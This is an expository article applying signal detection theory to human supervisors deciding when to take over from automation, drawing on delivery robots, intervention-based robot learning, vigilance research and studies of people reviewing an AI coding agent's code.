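# Signal detection theory applied to human decisions to override automation

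## The decision to take over as a detection problem

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how people or instruments decide between two states of the world when the evidence is noisy. Early work applied it to radar screens and faint tones, but it also applies to a person supervising an automated system, who must repeatedly decide from imperfect signs whether the system is about to fail and whether to step in. The theory treats separately how well the supervisor can tell a system in trouble from one running normally and how much evidence of trouble the supervisor requires before acting. This distinction matters for judging supervisors and for training robots and other automated agents, many of which now learn from records of when people stepped in.

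Baemin, a South Korean food-delivery service, has run delivery robots in Seoul's Gangnam district since February 2025. The fleet has grown from four robots to more than 20, and the robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention (Lee, 2026, *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*). One controller now looks after 20 or more robots, up from two or three at the start (*배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다*, 2026, in the Korean business outlet Edaily). Remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*).

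When a robot stops at the edge of a busy crosswalk, its controller must decide whether to take over or wait. The robot may be waiting for a gap in the crowd, in which case it will move off by itself in a few seconds. Or a wheel may have caught on the curb, and the robot will sit there until someone steers it free. The two cases look much alike on the camera feed for a while, so either choice can turn out wrong.

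To count decisions about taking over, an analyst can divide the operation into windows, each a period in which the supervisor decides once whether to take over. A takeover is any act by which the supervisor overrides, stops or replaces what the automation is doing. A window is failing if the automation, left alone, would do something during it that warrants a takeover, and sound if not. Each window has one of four possible outcomes, depending on whether it is failing or sound and whether the supervisor takes over.

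| | Supervisor takes over | Supervisor does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Automation would fail** | needed takeover | missed failure |
| **Automation would not fail** | needless takeover | window rightly left alone |

Psychologists call these four outcomes a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. Many people who supervise machines also work with warning devices, so it is clearer to keep "false alarm" for a device that goes off wrongly.

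The rows of the table are hard to fill in because they depend on whether the automation would have failed had nobody acted, and a takeover usually prevents anyone from finding out. A takeover log records only the columns, which show whether the supervisor took over.

The tools for analysing such a table date from the 1950s. Radar engineers needed a rule for deciding whether a trace on the screen was an echo or only noise. Psychologists had known since Gustav Fechner's work on lifted weights, published in 1860, that the same stimulus feels different from trial to trial. Wilson Tanner and John Swets combined these ideas in 1954 in a theory of how people detect faint lights, and *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), by David Green and Swets, became the standard text. By the 1980s researchers were also applying the theory to tasks that did not involve faint stimuli. *Signal Detection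 Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, which O'Brien and Feldman wrote under a NASA contract, lists studies of radiologists reading chest X-rays, of weather forecasts, and of people monitoring a system with the help of an automated alarm (Sorkin and Woods, 1985). More recently, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring artificial intelligence as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in.

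### The equal-variance model

Two rates summarise the four outcomes. The hit rate H is the probability that the supervisor takes over in a failing window, and the needless-takeover rate F is the probability of taking over in a sound one. The probability of missing a failure is therefore 1 − H, and the probability of rightly leaving a sound window alone is 1 − F.

Suppose the supervisor reduces everything visible in a window (how long the robot has stood still, how it is tilted, how dense the crowd is) to a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that the window is failing. This evidence varies among sound windows and is assumed to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Evidence from failing windows follows a curve with the same spread, hence "equal-variance", but a higher average. The two curves overlap because some sound windows look bad and some failing windows look fine.

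The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, d'. In a system-monitoring experiment by O'Brien and Feldman, people looked at gauges and judged whether a system was normal or malfunctioning. The readings averaged 3 when the system was normal and 4 when it was malfunctioning, with a standard deviation of 1.54 in both states, so a single gauge offered a d' of 1/1.54, or about 0.65. The numbers were easy to read, but the judgment was uncertain because the system could produce the same reading in either state. Four gauges with independent errors offer twice the sensitivity of one, about 1.30, because d' grows with the square root of the number of equally good sources.

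Next comes the decision. The supervisor takes over when the evidence exceeds some cut-off. Put the zero of the scale midway between the two averages, so that sound windows average −d'/2 and failing windows average +d'/2. The position of the cut-off on this scale is the criterion, c. A positive c means reluctance to take over, a negative c means readiness. H is then the area of the failing curve to the right of the cut-off, and F is the area of the sound curve to the right of the same cut-off. With Φ for the normal distribution function, which gives the area to the left of a point:

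H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Both equations run backwards. Write z for the inverse of Φ, so that z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtract one from the other and the criterion drops out; add them and the sensitivity drops out:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Anyone who knows a supervisor's hit rate and false-alarm rate can calculate both how well the supervisor detects automation failures and how cautious the supervisor is. The measure of detection ability does not depend on the supervisor's level of caution.

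The same cut-off can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is more convenient when considering the consequences of errors. Evidence of strength x is e^(d'x) times as likely in a failing window as in a sound one. The value of this ratio at the cut-off is the likelihood-ratio criterion, β, so ln β = c × d'. At c = 0, β is 1, and the supervisor takes over as soon as the evidence favours failure at all, regardless of how common failures are. With d' = 2 and c = 1, β is about 7.4, and the supervisor waits until the evidence is at least 7.4 times as likely under failure as under sound operation. With d' = 1 and the same c, β is only about 2.7, so c and β are not interchangeable when supervisors differ in sensitivity.

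With d' fixed at 2, a supervisor whose cut-off is c = −1 catches 98 percent of failures and takes over needlessly in 50 percent of sound windows. At c = 0 the two rates are 84 and 16 percent, and at c = 1 they are 50 and 2 percent. Plotting H against F for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, H = Φ(d' + z(F)). Changing the cut-off moves the supervisor along this curve, whose slope at each point equals β there. Only a change in d' moves the supervisor to a different curve. At d' = 0 the curve is the diagonal H = F, and the supervisor does no better than chance. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failing window shows stronger evidence than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.92 for d' = 2 and 0.76 for d' = 1.

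The model assumes that people use a fixed cut-off, and researchers have tested this. In 1971 Kubovy, Rapoport and Tversky had people classify heights as a man's or a woman's, two categories that overlap much as the model's curves do. O'Brien and Feldman, who review the experiment, report that the observed d' matched the value implied by the two distributions, and that the answers fitted a fixed cut-off better than one that varied at random. This is good support for the model in its standard setting, where people judge one number at a time, but a controller watching 20 camera feeds over a long shift has far more opportunity to let the cut-off drift.

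### A thousand windows

One set of numbers makes the model easier to follow. A supervisor watches 1,000 windows. The base rate π, the share that would end in failure if nobody acted, is 0.05, so 50 windows are failing and 950 are sound. The supervisor has d' = 2 and a criterion of c = 0, exactly midway. Then H = Φ(1), about 0.84, and F = Φ(−1), about 0.16. Multiplying out:

| | Takes over | Does not take over | Total |
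|---|---|---|---|
| **Would fail** | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| **Would not fail** | 151 | 799 | 950 |
| **Total** | 193 | 807 | 1,000 |

The supervisor catches most of the failures, but only 42 of the 193 takeovers were needed, a takeover precision of about 22 percent. The low precision comes from the base rate rather than a bias toward taking over, since a criterion of zero is by definition neutral. Sound windows outnumber failing ones 19 to 1, so mistaken takeovers in 16 percent of the sound windows outnumber correct takeovers in 84 percent of the failing ones. Even so, c = 0 may not be the best setting, because the best β depends on the base rate and on how harmful each kind of error is.

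Accuracy, the share of windows in which the choice was right, is a poor way to grade this supervisor. The supervisor scores 84.1 percent, while someone who never took over would score 95 percent. Accuracy is also unreliable for ranking supervisors who are paying attention, as a few variations on the example show.

| Supervisor | d' | c | Needed takeovers | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | All takeovers | Accuracy |
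|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 0 | 42 | 8 | 151 | 193 | 84.1% |
| Equally able, more reluctant | 2 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 22 | 47 | 95.3% |
| Less able, as many takeovers | 1 | 0.43 | 26 | 24 | 167 | 193 | 80.9% |
| Less able, very reluctant | 1 | 1.5 | 8 | 42 | 22 | 30 | 93.6% |

When failures are rare, accuracy mostly rewards leaving the automation alone. The very reluctant supervisor with d' = 1 misses 42 of 50 failures, yet its accuracy is more than nine points higher than the running example's. The number of takeovers doesn't show how well a supervisor discriminates either. Two of the supervisors in the table each take over 193 times, but one catches 42 failures and the other catches 26. The running example also takes over about four times as often as its more reluctant counterpart, although they discriminate equally well.

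The published figures from Seoul are of this kind. The 99.2 percent counts distance that nobody interrupted, so it includes any stretch where a controller should have stepped in but didn't, and the other 0.8 percent includes any needless takeovers. Interventions per delivery fell to an eighth, probably in large part because the robots got better and left fewer failing windows to catch. But over the same two years the number of robots per controller rose about tenfold. A person with 20 feeds sees less of each robot than a person with three, and may also want more evidence before turning away from the other 19. Either effect can lower the count even if the robots don't improve. Rojas also reports that the American operator Serve Robotics cut supervisor interventions by a third with new navigation software, but the same doubt applies there until someone checks a sample of the windows that supervisors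 left alone.

Status reports from the sidewalk robots further complicate the analysis in both fleets. Some takeovers begin when a robot signals to the operations center that it is stuck, so in those windows the supervisor is partly responding to an alarm.

### Takeover logs as training data

Engineers want takeover logs to help train robots. The simplest way to teach a robot from people is to have it copy demonstrations, but this works badly over long tasks. A small error puts the robot in a situation that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger error, and so on. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) cites the standard theoretical result that the robot's performance shortfall grows with the square of the task's length under plain copying, but only in proportion to the length if an expert supplies the right action in the situations the robot gets into. DAgger, the method behind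 that result, has an expert label every such situation. People find this tedious, and for a moving car or arm it is also unnatural, because the expert names actions without feeling their effects.

A supervisor who takes over supplies much the same data with less effort. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) compares this with the way people teach each other a trade. The expert watches, steps in where the learner goes wrong, corrects the mistake and hands back control. No one has to write a reward function, the numerical score that reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) normally requires. A company that already employs remote supervisors gets the data from its normal operations.

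What the data mean is less obvious. Engineers read a takeover log in three main ways, often in combination.

HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the human chooses when to step in, trains the robot to copy what the human did while in control. This assumes that the human acted well. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking was right at that moment, but a car trained on it learns to brake at the last second instead of learning to avoid that position. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of corrections directly. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks, for about 200,000 recorded steps, and their corrections scored worse than both a trained reference controller and ordinary human demonstrations. The sample is small, but *ROVE* (2026), on remotely controlled humanoid robots,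 also starts from the view that corrections are mixed in quality.

Luo and colleagues built their method on the fact that it is often easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. The robot receives a reward of −1 for the step that led to a takeover and 0 for every other step, and reinforcement learning trains it to avoid takeovers. In their benchmarks, this performed on average two to three times as well as the best versions of DAgger, with the widest margins where the simulated expert was poor. The quality of the correction matters much less here, but its timing matters a great deal, because takeovers have to coincide with the robot's errors. In the main simulated version, the supervisor takes over with a probability of about 0.95 when the robot's action falls short by more than a set margin. The supervisor in the running example is less dependable, with a hit rate of 0.84.

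The human data in *Q-OIL* also complicate the timing. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that, relative to the best available action, the robot's action at the moment of a takeover was hardly worse than its actions at other times. Before takeovers, however, progress had stalled or gone backwards. So the evidence people respond to seems to build up over several steps, and the last step is not necessarily the cause of the takeover. Reinforcement learning can reduce this problem by assigning some of the blame to earlier steps.

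If the supervisor was watching and did not intervene, the robot was presumably doing well enough. Spencer and colleagues combine this inference with the other two. Their method labels the early part of each stretch of robot control as good enough and the last part before a takeover as bad, and it copies the human's correction. It then fits a cost function that stays below a threshold for the good steps and above it for the bad ones. A robot car learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute's worth. The method needs so little expert control because it also learns from the stretches without intervention, which are plentiful and require no driving by the expert.

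The formal model behind this method assumes that the human takes over as soon as the robot leaves the region of good-enough behaviour, and never while it is inside. Such a supervisor would have H = 1 and F = 0, which is impossible with any finite d'. With a real supervisor, each needless takeover penalizes sound behaviour and each missed failure counts as approval of bad behaviour. For the supervisor with d' = 2 and c = 0, 151 of the 193 penalized windows would be sound. Supervisors may also fail to take over for reasons other than missing the problem, since Gaube and colleagues distinguish the ability to notice a problem from the authority, skill and means to act on it. If a supervisor sees the failure coming but cannot reach the controls in time, the log contains no takeover, just as it would if the supervisor were content.

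Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, come closest to building the detection model into the learning method. They too hold that a decision not to intervene carries information, and they model the decision explicitly. The supervisor compares the action he or she would take with the action the robot seems likely to take. If the first is better by Δ, the probability of a takeover is Φ(Δ − c), where c is the effort of stepping in. The same formula describes a supervisor who perceives Δ with normally distributed noise and acts when the result exceeds a cut-off, so it has the same form as the equation for H. However, Δ can take any value, while the basic model has only two states, and c is measured from Δ = 0 rather than from a midpoint. The robot's policy and the supervisor's expectations of the robot are both fitted to the log, but the engineers choose c. In the simulations they tuned it to keep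 takeovers under 30 percent.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) points out that earlier work mainly learns from the correction after it happens, and pays little attention to why or when the person decided to step in. It credits Korkmaz and Bıyık with modelling that decision, but notes that they did not test whether their model describes how people make it.

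## Sensitivity: how well supervisors tell failure from sound operation

If the supervisor in the running example drops from d' = 2 to d' = 1 and the criterion stays at c = 0, H falls from 0.84 to Φ(0.5), about 0.69, and F rises from 0.16 to Φ(−0.5), about 0.31. Over the 1,000 windows, the supervisor makes 35 needed takeovers instead of 42, and 293 needless ones instead of 151. Takeover precision falls from 22 percent to about 11. Unlike a shift of the criterion, a loss of sensitivity can increase both misses and needless takeovers.

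Since d' measures the gap between the two averages against the spread of the evidence, it falls when the spread grows. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, divide the spread into external noise, which is variation in the thing observed, and internal noise, which arises while the observer takes it in and thinks about it. If the two are independent, their variances add:

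d' = gap / √(σ²_external + σ²_internal)

The d' of 0.65 for a single gauge in O'Brien and Feldman's experiment is therefore a maximum, which only a reader with no internal noise can reach. If a reader's internal noise is as large as the external noise, d' falls to 0.46. Rest and practice can reduce internal noise, but raising d' above 0.65 requires more gauges or a bigger gap between the average readings for failure and sound operation.

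### How large and how visible the failure is

When a failure looks different enough from sound operation, most other factors stop affecting how well people detect it. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), drivers worked on visual tasks of various lengths and then saw a road scene with or without a hazard. How long they had looked away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected imminent hazards. These hazards were in plain view ahead, so d' was presumably very high. A delivery robot lying on its side would be similarly obvious to a remote controller, but one that had merely stopped would not.

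Small failures take time to become apparent. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people detect an unannounced decline in an automated aid's reliability. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75 or 90 percent of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower. Participants checked the aid's individual verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had deteriorated. Each participant completed 12 such scenarios.

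Tan and colleagues fitted psychometric functions, which give the probability of a response at each stimulus strength. Here, the response was having pressed the button by a certain trial, and the stimulus strength was the size of the drop. The fitted curves also yield a d' if an unchanged aid counts as sound and a 10-point drop as a failure.

| Initial reliability | Trials watched | Pressed with no drop | Pressed with a 10-point drop | Implied d' |
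|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 2% | 14% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 100 | 31% | 91% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 20 | 1% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 9% | 94% | 2.9 |

These values describe a participant with average readiness to report, and participants differed widely. Still, d' about doubled between trial 20 and trial 100. Five times as much independent evidence would multiply d' by √5, or about 2.2, so participants used most of the evidence from the extra trials.

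Under the detection model, people discriminated better with the 90 percent aid than with the 75 percent aid, and wanted more evidence before reporting a drop in accuracy (c was about −0.1, against −0.4). Tan and colleagues' own measure, the drop at which half the reports would have come in, was lower for the 75 percent aid after 100 trials (2.5 points, against 4.6), but 31 percent of people with that aid also reported a drop that had not happened. A drop is easier to detect with the 90 percent aid because a fall from 90 to 80 percent doubles the expected errors per 100 trials, from 10 to 20, while a fall from 75 to 65 percent raises them from 25 to 35, and error counts around 25 vary more by chance. The greater reluctance to report a drop with the 90 percent aid fits Tan and colleagues' suggestion that people who have seen an aid do well attribute its first errors to bad luck.

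### Knowing what would reveal the fault

People watching the scratch-detecting aid knew what an error looked like, but supervisors of more complicated work often don't. They can look directly at a fault and still have no usable evidence that the automation has failed.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each person did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the other two. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent or edit the file. Afterwards they rated their confidence in the final solution from 1 to 5.

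They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. The rate varied enormously from task to task, and confidence hardly varied at all.

| Task | Silent defect | What reveals it | Fixed | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | Two classes sharing an exact boundary | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Drops people from their second class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
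| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first reading, not its latest | A repeated reading out of time order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest made | An early request placed late in the list | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | Leaves "HIIT" and "hiit" as separate tags | Duplicates in mixed case | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge with an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

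What participants checked helps explain the right-hand columns. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks, so few of them were idle. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Rerunning an example that never touches the defect gives the same output whether the code is sound or not. The gap between the two averages is therefore zero, so the d' of that evidence is also zero, however carefully the person reads the result.

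In 40 cases people tested a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these the test could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the participant misread the evidence, and in another four the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. The remaining 26 ended in a repair, and two more repairs came from inspecting and editing the code by hand. The detection model covers only the steps up to recognition, so it does not explain the four failures to repair a recognised defect.

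Separating sensitivity from criterion requires both the catch rate and the rate at which people needlessly changed correct code. Still, the differences in catch rates between tasks seem to reflect sensitivity, since the same kind of participant worked under the same instructions throughout and nobody knew in advance which tasks contained a defect. Success also rose with self-rated programming skill. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, though these figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable association with success.

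People's confidence ratings were useless as a warning that they had missed a defect, since 34 of the 43 ratings they gave after a miss were a 4 or a 5. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed one, though finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were also somewhat informative, mainly when compared with each person's usual rating.

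After three tasks, the participants saw how well their solutions had worked. In the second round they fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent, although they were about as likely as before to do some extra checking. They improved most clearly at recognising what the results meant, and their tests may also have become better targeted. The feedback could also have made them more suspicious, as one participant said it did, so some of the gain may reflect a change in their criterion rather than in their sensitivity.

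A visible failure had a less certain effect. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Overall, people were no better at fixing silent defects after a visible failure than before it.

### Divided attention

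Supervisors who know exactly what a failure looks like still have to be watching to detect it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people three tasks in a simulated flight: steering by hand, managing fuel, and monitoring an automated routine that detected system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every 10 minutes for others. The experiment had four 30-minute sessions.

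After about 20 minutes under automation, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability had no effect. So participants could see and recognise the failures, but once the automation looked predictable, they seem to have turned their attention to the steering and fuel tasks. Trust in a nearly perfect machine can't fully explain this, because the constant condition included automation that was consistently poor.

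A stricter criterion could account for some of this. But if steady automation simply made people want more evidence, it should also have done so when monitoring was their only task. This argument is good but not conclusive, because a failure that is obvious to anyone looking straight at it will meet even a strict criterion.

Automation in practice may fail only once a shift, or less often. Molloy and Parasuraman studied the single-failure case in 1996, and Gyles and colleagues cite their work as one of the demonstrations that detection also declines over time in naturalistic tasks. Single-failure experiments are closer to the real job but harder to analyse. Each person produces only one hit or one miss, so an experimenter can compare the share of people in each group who caught the failure, but can't work out any individual's H.

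The square-root rule gives an estimate of how much divided attention lowers sensitivity. Suppose the supervisor with d' = 2 gathers evidence steadily through a window, then starts spending half of each window on something else. Halving the evidence cuts d' to 2/√2, about 1.4, and at c = 0 the hit rate falls from 84 to 76 percent. Splitting attention evenly over 20 feeds would cut d' to 2/√20, about 0.45, if the controller missed all the evidence that appeared on a feed while looking at the others. But some failures persist, such as a robot stuck against a curb, and a controller who looks late can still see them.

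### Why detections fall with time on watch

During the Second World War, radar operators became much less likely to detect a signal the longer they were on watch. According to Gawron's *The Watching* (2019), the decline was greatest when signals were brief, faint and improbable. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Hundreds of laboratory studies have reproduced it, sometimes within the first five minutes.

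Detection also declines over time when people supervise a self-driving car. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people watch the road for hazards in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. By the end, participants detected 30 percent fewer hazards than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018), and reacted more slowly. They also described the task as demanding and stressful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that monitoring is restful and people merely get bored.

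This result is compatible with the scratch-inspection experiment, where d' rose with time. Participants there could accumulate evidence across trials about a single question, whether the aid had got worse. In the simulated car, the driver had to judge each hazard separately, and half an hour of watching gave no evidence about the next one.

A supervisor's hit rate may fall for several reasons. The supervisor may be losing sensitivity, or may still tell failures from sound operation as well as before but have become more reluctant to act, perhaps after learning how rare failures are. The supervisor's attention may also lapse, and during a lapse what is on the screen has no influence on the response. In the running example, all three can produce the same number of missed failures.

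| What has changed | H | F | Needed takeovers | Missed failures | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (d' = 2, c = 0) | 0.84 | 0.16 | 42 | 8 | 151 |
| Sensitivity falls to d' = 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 35 | 15 | 293 |
| Criterion rises to c = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 35 | 15 | 63 |
| Supervisor lapses in 18% of windows, taking no action | 0.69 | 0.13 | 35 | 15 | 124 |

These supervisors can be distinguished only by their needless takeovers. Even with that information, the standard formulas give misleading results for the last row. For H = 0.69 and F = 0.13, they give d' = 1.6 and c = 0.3, which suggests that the supervisor has become less able to tell failure from sound operation and more reluctant to take over. But neither d' nor c has changed in the windows the supervisor attended to.

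#### When needless responses are too rare to count

In many vigilance experiments, people raise very few false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) describes the resulting floor effect. If false alarms are already rare at the start, a stricter criterion can't visibly reduce them, and the data look the same as if sensitivity had fallen.

An invented case shows how a observed rate of zero needless responses can create a false loss of sensitivity. An observer detects 90 percent of signals early in a session and 70 percent late in it, and makes no needless responses in 200 sound trials in either period. Since z(0) is minus infinity, the analyst must replace the zero, commonly with half an event in 200 trials, or 0.0025. That gives d' = 4.1 early and 3.3 late. But suppose d' had stayed at 4.1 and only the criterion had moved. The true F late in the session would then be about 0.0002, or one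 needless response in 5,500 sound trials, which is too rare to measure in 200 trials. In that case, the apparent loss of sensitivity comes entirely from using the same substitute for zero in both periods. The error also affects β, which is calculated from the same two rates.

For decades, the usual view was that sensitivity falls during sustained watching, at least in fast-paced tasks that demand a lot of processing. Resource depletion theory explains this by saying that watching uses up mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Thomson, Besner and Smilek disputed this view in 2016, arguing from the results of an online task with word meanings that declines in performance do not consistently reflect a decline in perceptual sensitivity. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, replied that the task was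 unlike a traditional vigilance task and that Thomson and his co-authors had misread the earlier research. A replication with 130 people, *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019), then reproduced the 2016 results with corrected detection measures but not with the traditional ones. Because the result depends on which measures are used, the experiment can't settle whether sensitivity falls.

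#### What psychometric curves add

The underlying trouble is a shortage of data. Gyles and colleagues point out that hits and needless responses supply two numbers, while a model with sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses has four unknowns. The way round this is to vary the strength of the signal from trial to trial and fit a curve. If x is the strength, k the cut-off, σ the observer's noise, λ the probability of a lapse and g the probability of responding during one, then

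P(response at x) = λg + (1 − λ) Φ((x − k)/σ)

Each unknown now affects the curve differently. A stricter cut-off shifts it to the right, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because supervisors sometimes fail to respond even to an unmistakable signal, and guesses raise the bottom.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared such curves for the first and last blocks of a visual task with 99 young adults. They found evidence for a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and lapses. Later work has mostly found the criterion shift and the lapses, but not the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found this pattern in existing data from 553 people who had done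 a different task. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found these three changes in an online experiment, but no strong evidence for or against a loss of sensitivity. Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in the preregistered replication *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to the criterion and lapses.

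*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* provides the clearest evidence against a loss of sensitivity over time. Its 356 participants watched pairs of small visual markers and reported when the two were unusually far apart. The experimenters added moving visual noise and ran 40 trials a minute, conditions that older research suggested would reduce sensitivity. Participants adopted a stricter criterion, lapsed more often, and became less likely to guess during a lapse that a signal was present. Model comparisons gave decisive evidence against any loss of sensitivity. An earlier study had seemed to show such a loss, but a reanalysis traced it to a badly specified model.

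Gyles and colleagues ran the version closest to supervising a machine. Their participants saw a column of three-digit readings every second and a half and judged whether the numbers came from the higher of two overlapping distributions, much as O'Brien and Feldman's participants did with gauges. Between the first and last four minutes, participants lapsed more often, but the internal noise in their estimates fell, so they became slightly more accurate on the trials they attended to. These changes partly cancelled out, so the observed response rates changed only modestly.

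The evidence therefore favours a stricter criterion and lapses as the general causes of the decrement, at least in laboratory tasks of this kind. The result from the simulated car is harder to explain. Detections fell while the rate of needless responses held steady, but a stricter criterion alone would have lowered both, as would lapses. A fall in sensitivity combined with a somewhat stricter criterion would fit, but drivers saw each hazard only briefly, and the hit rate and needless-response rate can't by themselves rule out a mixture of all three.

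Whether inattention appears as a lapse or as lost sensitivity also depends on the length of the window. A person whose mind wanders during a 1.5-second trial misses all the evidence. A supervisor whose mind wanders for 15 seconds of a 30-second window with a delivery robot still has half the evidence and decides on the basis of what the robot does, but with a d' of 1.4 instead of 2. Across many such windows, wandering attention that researchers would model as lapses in the laboratory would appear in the takeover log largely as reduced sensitivity.

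## How the costs of error set the criterion

However well a supervisor can detect failures, they must still decide how much evidence of trouble justifies an override. The answer depends on how common failures are and what each kind of error costs. When a delivery robot pauses at a crosswalk, a needless takeover wastes some of the controller's time, while a missed failure may leave the robot blocking the way. Signal detection theory gives a formula for the criterion that minimizes the expected cost.

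### Deriving the criterion

Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, that a needless takeover costs C_N and that a missed failure costs C_M. Let p be the probability that the window is failing, given the evidence in it. Taking over then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_N, and leaving the robot alone has an expected cost of p × C_M. Taking over is cheaper when

p/(1 − p) > C_N/C_M

The left-hand side is the odds of failure after the supervisor has seen the evidence. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds beforehand, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Solving for the likelihood ratio gives the value it has to exceed:

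β* = [(1 − π)/π] × [C_N/C_M]

Since ln β = c × d', the best cut-off on the evidence scale is

c* = ln β*/d'

The operator should take over when the probability p that the automation has failed exceeds C_N/(C_N + C_M), where C_N is the cost of a needless takeover and C_M is the cost of a missed failure. This threshold is 50 percent if the two errors cost the same, and 5 percent if a missed failure costs 19 times as much as a needless takeover.

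Correct outcomes are rarely free, because even a needed takeover uses up a controller's time. The general formula assigns a value V to each of the four outcomes. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive it for perceptual judgments, and Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, apply it to people working with automation:

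β* = [(1 − π)/π] × [(V_left alone − V_needless)/(V_needed − V_missed)]

The ratio is the advantage of choosing correctly in a sound window divided by the advantage of choosing correctly in a failing one. Suppose any takeover costs 1, needed or not, and a missed failure costs 20. The advantage is then 1 in a sound window and 20 − 1 = 19 in a failing one, so the ratio is 1/19.

Maniscalco and colleagues point out that the formula works only if both advantages are positive. If a robot is already toppling and the controller can't act in time, even a needed takeover saves nothing. The denominator is then zero or negative, no finite criterion is best, and the controller should leave the robot alone. If both advantages are negative, the formula gives the worst criterion instead of the best.

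Anything that changes the odds of failure also changes the optimal criterion, β*. Failure is more likely when an alarm sounds than when it is silent, so a supervisor with an alarm needs a different criterion for each case.

### The running example with two sets of costs

In the running example, 50 of 1,000 windows are failing and the supervisor has d' = 2. If the two errors are equally bad, β* is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and c* is ln 19/2, or 1.47. The hit rate H is then Φ(1 − 1.47), about 0.32, and the false-alarm rate F is Φ(−1 − 1.47), about 0.007. The supervisor catches 16 failures, misses 34 and takes over needlessly 6 times.

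A supervisor with this sensitivity who minimizes total errors misses about two failures in three. The supervisor makes about 40 errors in all, compared with 159 at c = 0 and 50 with no supervisor. Any other criterion would produce more errors, although an auditor who saw only the 34 missed failures might conclude that the supervisor had not been paying attention.

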